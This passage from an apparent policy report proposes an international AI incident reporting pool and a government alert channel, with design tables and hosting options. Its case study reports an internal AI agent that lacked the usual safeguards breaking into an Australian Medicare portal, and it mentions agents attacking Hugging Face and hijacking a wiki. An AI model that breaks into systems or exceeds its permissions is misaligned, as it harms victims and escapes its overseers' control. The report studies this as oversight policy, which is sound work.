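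But Johnson already knew where his aircraft were, whereas a president may not know what an AI company's agents are doing, because no comprehensive federal law requires the company to report it. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, a hotline to Canberra would not have helped if nobody in Washington knew about the breach. An alert channel therefore needs domestic reporting rules much more than it needs an international pool of reports. Those rules also need short deadlines, because a warning loses most of its value if a company takes 15 days to tell its own government.

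The channel would still need some things that a routine system provides, starting with a shared definition of "serious". Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, warns that without common criteria one government could misread a technical accident as an attack. Officials could use a simple test based on the health regulations, asking whether an AI incident caused or nearly caused grave harm, whether it was of a new kind, whether it could reach systems in other countries, and whether another government could mistake it for an attack. They would have to send an alert if at least two answers were yes. The Hugging Face breach would easily meet that threshold, because it was new and the agents were attacking outside systems over the internet. The refund agent that paid the wrong customers probably would not.

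Both sides also need named officials who answer at any hour. The military hotline between the United States and China allows 48 hours for a reply, and American officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up, according to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline'* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. An attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face would probably be over before a reply came two days later.

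Messages can also get lost inside the government that receives them. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket, and Russian radar operators thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached them. An AI warning sent from one finance ministry to another could fail in the same way if the receiving country's military and cybersecurity staff don't see it.

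Drills would expose such failures before a real emergency. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline tested the connection by exchanging messages every hour. An AI drill should also test whether the other side understands the message. Officials could send a report of an invented incident, time how long the other side took to reach a technical expert, and ask that expert to explain what the report meant. If the expert explained "the agent left its sandbox" as "the agent attacked us", the officials would have found a translation problem.

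Regular exchanges of less sensitive reports would give the same people practice with real cases. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, called for a "habit of talking" in the title of their commentary on the September summit. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested beginning with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. This seems the most realistic start, since the two governments could exchange reports of a few dozen harmless incidents and use a shared list of terms long before they agreed on a database.

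### False alarms, accusations and silence

Suppose a false alarm costs the recipient €100,000 in overtime and lost service, while a correct warning saves it €10 million. On those invented figures, a warning is worth sending whenever the chance that it is right exceeds

€100,000 ÷ €10,000,000 = 1%

But a government that sent every warning just above that threshold would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and the recipient would soon stop reading. The calculation also leaves out the worst false alarms, which could lead a country to disconnect a hospital network or put its forces on alert. Each message should therefore include a grade such as "possible" or "probable". A low grade would justify checking logs but not shutting down a power station. If a warning turns out to be wrong, the sender should send a correction.

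Warnings can also sound like accusations. India and China both disputed findings that their manufacturers were at fault, and governments would probably defend their leading AI developers even more strongly. Bessent's wording reduces this problem, since a government that reports an incident with its own model accuses nobody else. But it creates another problem, because that government has to admit fault to a rival.

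The hardest message to write may be one that asks another government about the source of an attack. If an unknown AI agent breaks into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might want to ask whether it is American before assuming that an American spy agency sent it. The channel should allow such questions and set a deadline for a first reply, as the health regulations do for rumours. The request could list the attacking addresses and the time of the attack without naming a culprit. Similarly, the FDA's test methods let foreign regulators look for the contaminant in 2008 before anyone had settled who was to blame.

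Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the answer. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could claim that a test agent had escaped, and a real accident would look much the same from outside. The best evidence might come from stopping the agent at a time announced in advance. If Washington said 14:00 and every attack ended then, Beijing would at least know that the Americans could control the agent. That would not prove the attack had been an accident, so investigators would still need the logs.

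The most likely failure is that a government doesn't respond. After the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to Dominican Republic Post. Governments may avoid a hotline when they are angry, don't yet know what happened or fear that an answer will commit them to something. An automatic acknowledgement within an hour would help with some of these problems by confirming receipt without conceding anything.

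A year without warnings on the channel is also hard to interpret. There may have been no serious incidents, companies may have hidden some, or officials may have decided not to pass them on. The two governments could exchange a short signed statement every month, even when neither knew of anything to report. An official who wanted to conceal an incident would then have to sign a false statement, which is riskier than staying quiet.

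## A shared AI incident system assembled from these parts

The design proposed here is built around national offices, much as the WHO programme relies on its national centres. One call to a national office can start either a routine report or an urgent warning. The design adds a shared pool of records and a separate route for emergencies. No government has adopted it, and some of its parts are untested on AI incidents.

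### Seven choices

In November 2025, Wei and Heim set out seven choices that designers of any AI incident reporting system face. The table gives the proposed option for each choice and the main alternative.

| Choice | Proposal | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | The pool exists for learning; each country holds companies to account under its own law | One system for both |
| Who submits and who receives | Developers, customers, users, victims, employees and outside testers report to a national body; only national bodies send records to the pool | Companies report directly to an international agency |
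| Type of incident | Safety incidents, and violations of rights that a witness can describe; attacks on AI systems stay with cybersecurity agencies | All types in one pool |
| How far the risk has developed | Harm and near misses | Undiscovered or unexploited faults as well |
| Enforcement | Mandatory for large developers at home, voluntary between governments | A treaty with penalties |
| Anonymity | The national body knows who reported; the pool does not | Fully anonymous reports |
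| What follows a report | The pool shares information; national authorities investigate and penalise | A pool with the power to audit companies |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices, because people report less candidly if they fear a fine. Wei and Heim's best example of a system built for learning is NASA's aviation scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration had NASA run the entire scheme because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots trust it more. A country could copy this by sending mandatory reports to its AI regulator and voluntary reports of near misses to its AI safety institute. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, which is another reason not to rely on a regulator alone. However, the two offices may each hold only part of the information about an incident, so they would need to use the same case number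 for each incident.

An international agency that took reports directly from companies would code them more consistently and skip a step. But it could not compel a company to report, and governments would have to let it see everything, which the United States and China would almost certainly refuse to do.

A more realistic alternative is for governments to keep their own records rather than pool them, and to answer each other's questions, as insurers do in Sentinel. Governments would reveal less this way, but they would only find patterns that somebody had thought to ask about. If a shop in one country and a hotel in another suffer from the same faulty update, neither government has a reason to ask the other.

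### From a national office to the pool

A report would pass through five steps:

1. The national body checks that the report has the minimum elements and decides whether it is urgent.
2. Its staff give the case a number, code the facts and store the full file at home.
3. They send a short common record to the pool within 14 days. If the case is urgent, they also warn the countries at risk within 24 hours.
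4. The pool's staff look for duplicates, linked cases and patterns, and tell members what they find.
5. Each government decides what to do, and sends a follow-up record when the facts change.

The common record would have three levels of access. In this table, "mandatory" means that the sender must answer but may answer "unknown".

| Field | Status | Public | Member governments | Country at immediate risk |
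|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | Mandatory | A substitute number | Yes | Yes |
| Start and end of the event | Mandatory | Month only | Yes | Yes |
| Countries where the system ran and where it did harm | Mandatory | Region only | Yes | Yes |
| Application, model and version | Mandatory | After 90 days | Yes, but "unreleased model" is an acceptable answer | Yes |
| What the system did | Mandatory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
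| Type and severity of harm, or "near miss" | Mandatory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspected cause, its grade and who judged it | Optional | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions, and safeguards switched off | Optional | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of people affected, and amount of use | Optional | Rounded | Rounded | Yes |
| Victim's name | Withheld | No | No | If the victim is in that country |
| The flaw and how the system exploited it | Withheld | No | After a fix, if the sender agrees | Yes |
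| Prompts and logs | Withheld | No | No | Only what responders need |
| Reporter's identity | Withheld | No | No | No |

The country at risk would get the most detail because it has to stop the harm. That detail would go directly from one government to another and never enter the pool, so a thief who copied the pool would not get a list of unfixed flaws. Members could still learn a lot about a rival country's developers from the fields in the pool, so the secrecy problem would be milder but not solved.

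### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament.

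The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California. Published accounts give both dates, so the common record needs a single time zone.

Suppose the proposed system had existed by then, with the United States and Australia as members and a 72-hour deadline for developers. The case would have counted as urgent because it was new, it crossed a border, and Australia could have mistaken it for a foreign attack.

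| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the design would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent entered the portal | Nothing, until somebody noticed |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally | The 72 hours begin |
| 15 August | OpenAI sent nothing | OpenAI reports to the American body and to its Australian counterpart |
| 16 August | Neither government sent or received a warning | The American body sends Australia the server, the flaw, the time of access and a contact; Australia acknowledges receipt |
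| 29 August | No shared record existed | The coded record reaches the pool, without the server's name or the flaw |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI sends any new findings under the same case number |
| 11–15 September | Services Australia read the email, confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | Australian staff have already done this in August |
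| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | The national body has already told them |
| 2 October | OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian agency | OpenAI files a new record, linked to the first |

The record in the pool would have been short:

- **Time:** 18 June 2026, about 18:00 to 19:00 UTC
- **Countries:** system's location unknown; harm in Australia
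- **System:** internal OpenAI agent, unreleased version
- **Action:** ran commands on an outside server without permission
- **Harm:** read non-public files; no patient records found
- **Safeguards:** those of public models absent
- **Cause:** pending

The failed attempt on the health institute would have been recorded separately, as a linked near miss. After Services Australia fixed the flaw, the public would have seen an entry about an AI agent entering a government website in the Pacific region that June, with OpenAI's name added later. Australia could have published more at any time.

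### Where the warning could still have failed

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach the office from elsewhere in the Australian government. The proposed system would have brought the warning forward by roughly a month, but it could not have shortened the first 55 days. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to search billions of old test and training runs, so better monitoring by OpenAI would have helped Australia more than any reporting rule.

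OpenAI might also have missed the deadline. It said it wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). A low threshold for a first report would remove that reason for waiting, since the company could file before it knew the cause. It would not help if the company preferred to stay silent. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Employees in that position need a way to report directly to the national body.

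The next weak point is that the American body does not exist. Neither federal nor Californian law required OpenAI to report the breach. The design therefore has the developer also report to the victim's country, as drug companies do when they sell in several markets. Australia could require this without waiting for the United States to act.

Even a prompt report can go to the wrong place. Services Australia has a cybersecurity operations centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The email was reasonably informative, describing what the model had done, naming an affected page and offering evidence. But OpenAI presented it as a notice about a "security vulnerability", and staff spent the next working days checking whether the vulnerability was real. They might have moved faster if OpenAI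 had stated in the first line that an AI agent had already used the flaw.

A new contact list would not make a slow agency faster. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit's finding that Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Privacy cases involve different work, but this record is a reason to send AI warnings to a national body with its own duty officers. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency also lacked the legal power to make outside companies share information about breaches involving its credentials. A national body would need the power to make companies share information, because without it the body could only ask OpenAI for more details.

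This was also an easy case, since the two countries are allies and the agent seems to have taken no personal data. If the agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's server, the American body would have had to tell Beijing that an unreleased American model had broken into a government computer, and explain how. The body might well have waited for political approval and missed the 24-hour deadline.

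In November, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that these include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents with a deadline, and exploring legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The government also plans an AI safety regulator and legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that so far this creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The review also suggested considering a crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Such a crime could make companies more careful, but it could also make their lawyers slower to approve a report, so the protection for disclosures should come into force at the same time.

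### Who should host the pool

None of the existing candidates has a mandate to run a confidential pool of AI incident reports from governments.

| | OECD | A UN body | Network of national AI institutes | Independent foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current mandate | Economic and social policy, including AI principles and a common incident form | Depends on the body; the International Telecommunication Union covers telecoms, and the UN's scientific panel on AI assesses research | Joint research and methods for testing advanced AI | None until governments write one |
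| Membership | Mostly rich countries; not China | Nearly every state | Ten founding members, including the United States, the EU and Australia; not China | Open to any government that accepts its rules |
| Trust | High among members, low in Beijing | Broad, but politics could slow it | High among allies | Has to earn it |
| Funding | Contributions from members | Contributions from states, some of which pay late or leave | Each government funds its own institute | No income at first |
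| Technical skill | Strong on definitions and statistics | Uneven | Strongest on advanced models | Would have to hire |

The OECD has the most relevant experience, because its monitor already applies a definition of harm to thousands of news stories. For example, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) explains why, in July 2026, the software classified a worldwide ChatGPT outage as not having caused harm under the OECD's framework. But the site carries a warning not to treat its entries as the official views of the OECD or its members, and handling confidential reports from governments is a different job from classifying news stories.

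A UN body would be the natural choice to run the system if universal membership mattered most. Wei and Heim note that the UN's advisory group on AI has called for a global incident reporting system, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs three reporting systems for different kinds of nuclear facility. The United States, Russia and China all take part in the one for power plants, so rivals can share reports about a sensitive technology through an international agency. But the IAEA had decades to build its technical staff, and no comparable agency exists for AI.

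On balance, a small foundation looks best. The OECD could keep responsibility for the form, and the national institutes could lend engineers. Governments could set the foundation up in Switzerland, where Chinese and American regulators already work together in ICH, and give neither country enough seats to control the board. If states later created a technical agency for AI, the pool could move there. Funding is the weakest part of the proposal, because the foundation would need guaranteed money for perhaps five years and may embarrass the governments most able to provide it.

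### Where to begin

The WHO programme started with ten countries that already had national systems. Few jurisdictions could start an AI pool on that basis. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim had found reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI only in China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York will soon join them, and Australia may follow. The EU, South Korea and Australia would be a plausible first group, perhaps with Japan and Britain joining voluntarily.

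They could begin with ordinary harms such as wrong payments, invented legal citations and leaks of personal data. The AI Incident Database records a suitable case, a 2025 data breach involving ChatGPT and applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales. The state agency responded by restricting staff use of unauthorised AI platforms. Another government could learn from this, and sharing it would reveal no secrets. The entry lists OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer that harmed the applicants, although the agency's response suggests that unauthorised use was at least part of the cause. Officials could use cases like this to practise separating facts from blame.

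There is a good argument for starting instead with severe incidents at the leading developers. These are few enough for experts to study one at a time, and they are the ones that frighten ministers. Australia's government ordered a review because an AI agent had entered its computers, and it probably would not have ordered one over a shop's refunds. A pool that covered only chatbot errors for five years might lose its funding before it dealt with anything dangerous. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to work with Australia on how developers and governments disclose such incidents.

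But the two kinds of incident need different arrangements. Urgent warnings about severe incidents need only a contact list, a short form and some drills, so governments could start them within months. The pool could start at the same time with ordinary harms. Redacted records of severe incidents could be added later, once coders in different countries usually chose the same basic terms and the host had passed a serious security test.

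The founding members should invite China at the start, before they settle the vocabulary. In 2025 its foreign ministry published a plan that supports international sharing of information on AI threats, although Wei and Heim note that nobody knows how China would carry it out. An offer limited to ordinary incidents would be a low-risk way to find out.

### Objections to the design

Many AI incidents are also cybersecurity incidents, which companies already report. Wei and Heim distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from outsiders. The Medicare breach was a safety incident for OpenAI, because its agent harmed an outsider, and a security incident for Services Australia, because an outsider broke in. A second report would waste time during an emergency, so governments should accept one report and add a few questions about the model,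 its permissions and its safeguards. The national body and the cybersecurity agency would then share the case number. This would cover most break-ins, but not wrong refunds or a chatbot that encourages delusions, because no cybersecurity agency is responsible for those.

Small states may worry about the cost. If a country of two million people received four reports a week and each took three hours to check and code, the work would take 12 hours a week, or about a third of one job. The foundation could provide the software, as UMC does for drugs. Keeping someone on duty all night is much harder for a small country, so neighbouring countries could share a duty desk. Small states would also need outside experts to judge technical warnings, and it's not clear who would pay for that.

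Companies could gain influence over the pool because they hold most of the evidence, but excluding them entirely would not work. Wei and Heim observe that independent AI databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, partly because industry and government have not committed to them. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. By contrast, an American database of dam incidents combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. An AI pool should take companies' reports but give them no seats on the board, and governments should collect any industry fee themselves.

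Having several sources for the same event also helps. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. If users, victims and employees can all report an AI incident, a developer has less control over what the national body knows.

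The hardest objection to answer is that the United States and China might join but send nothing. No voluntary system can prevent that. Reports from victims would fill part of the gap, as would reports that developers must file in other countries where they operate. Once Australia knew about the Medicare breach, it could have added it to the pool without American help. But the system would still miss a failure inside an American or Chinese laboratory that harmed nobody abroad.

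The foundation could publish how many records each member sends and compare them with incidents that companies and journalists have made public. That would at least stop anyone from taking a lack of reports as evidence of safety. If many public incidents were still missing from the pool after a few years, members should stop presenting it as a check on the most dangerous AI systems. It could still help them catch faulty updates and wrong payments, and a few countries might think that worth paying for.
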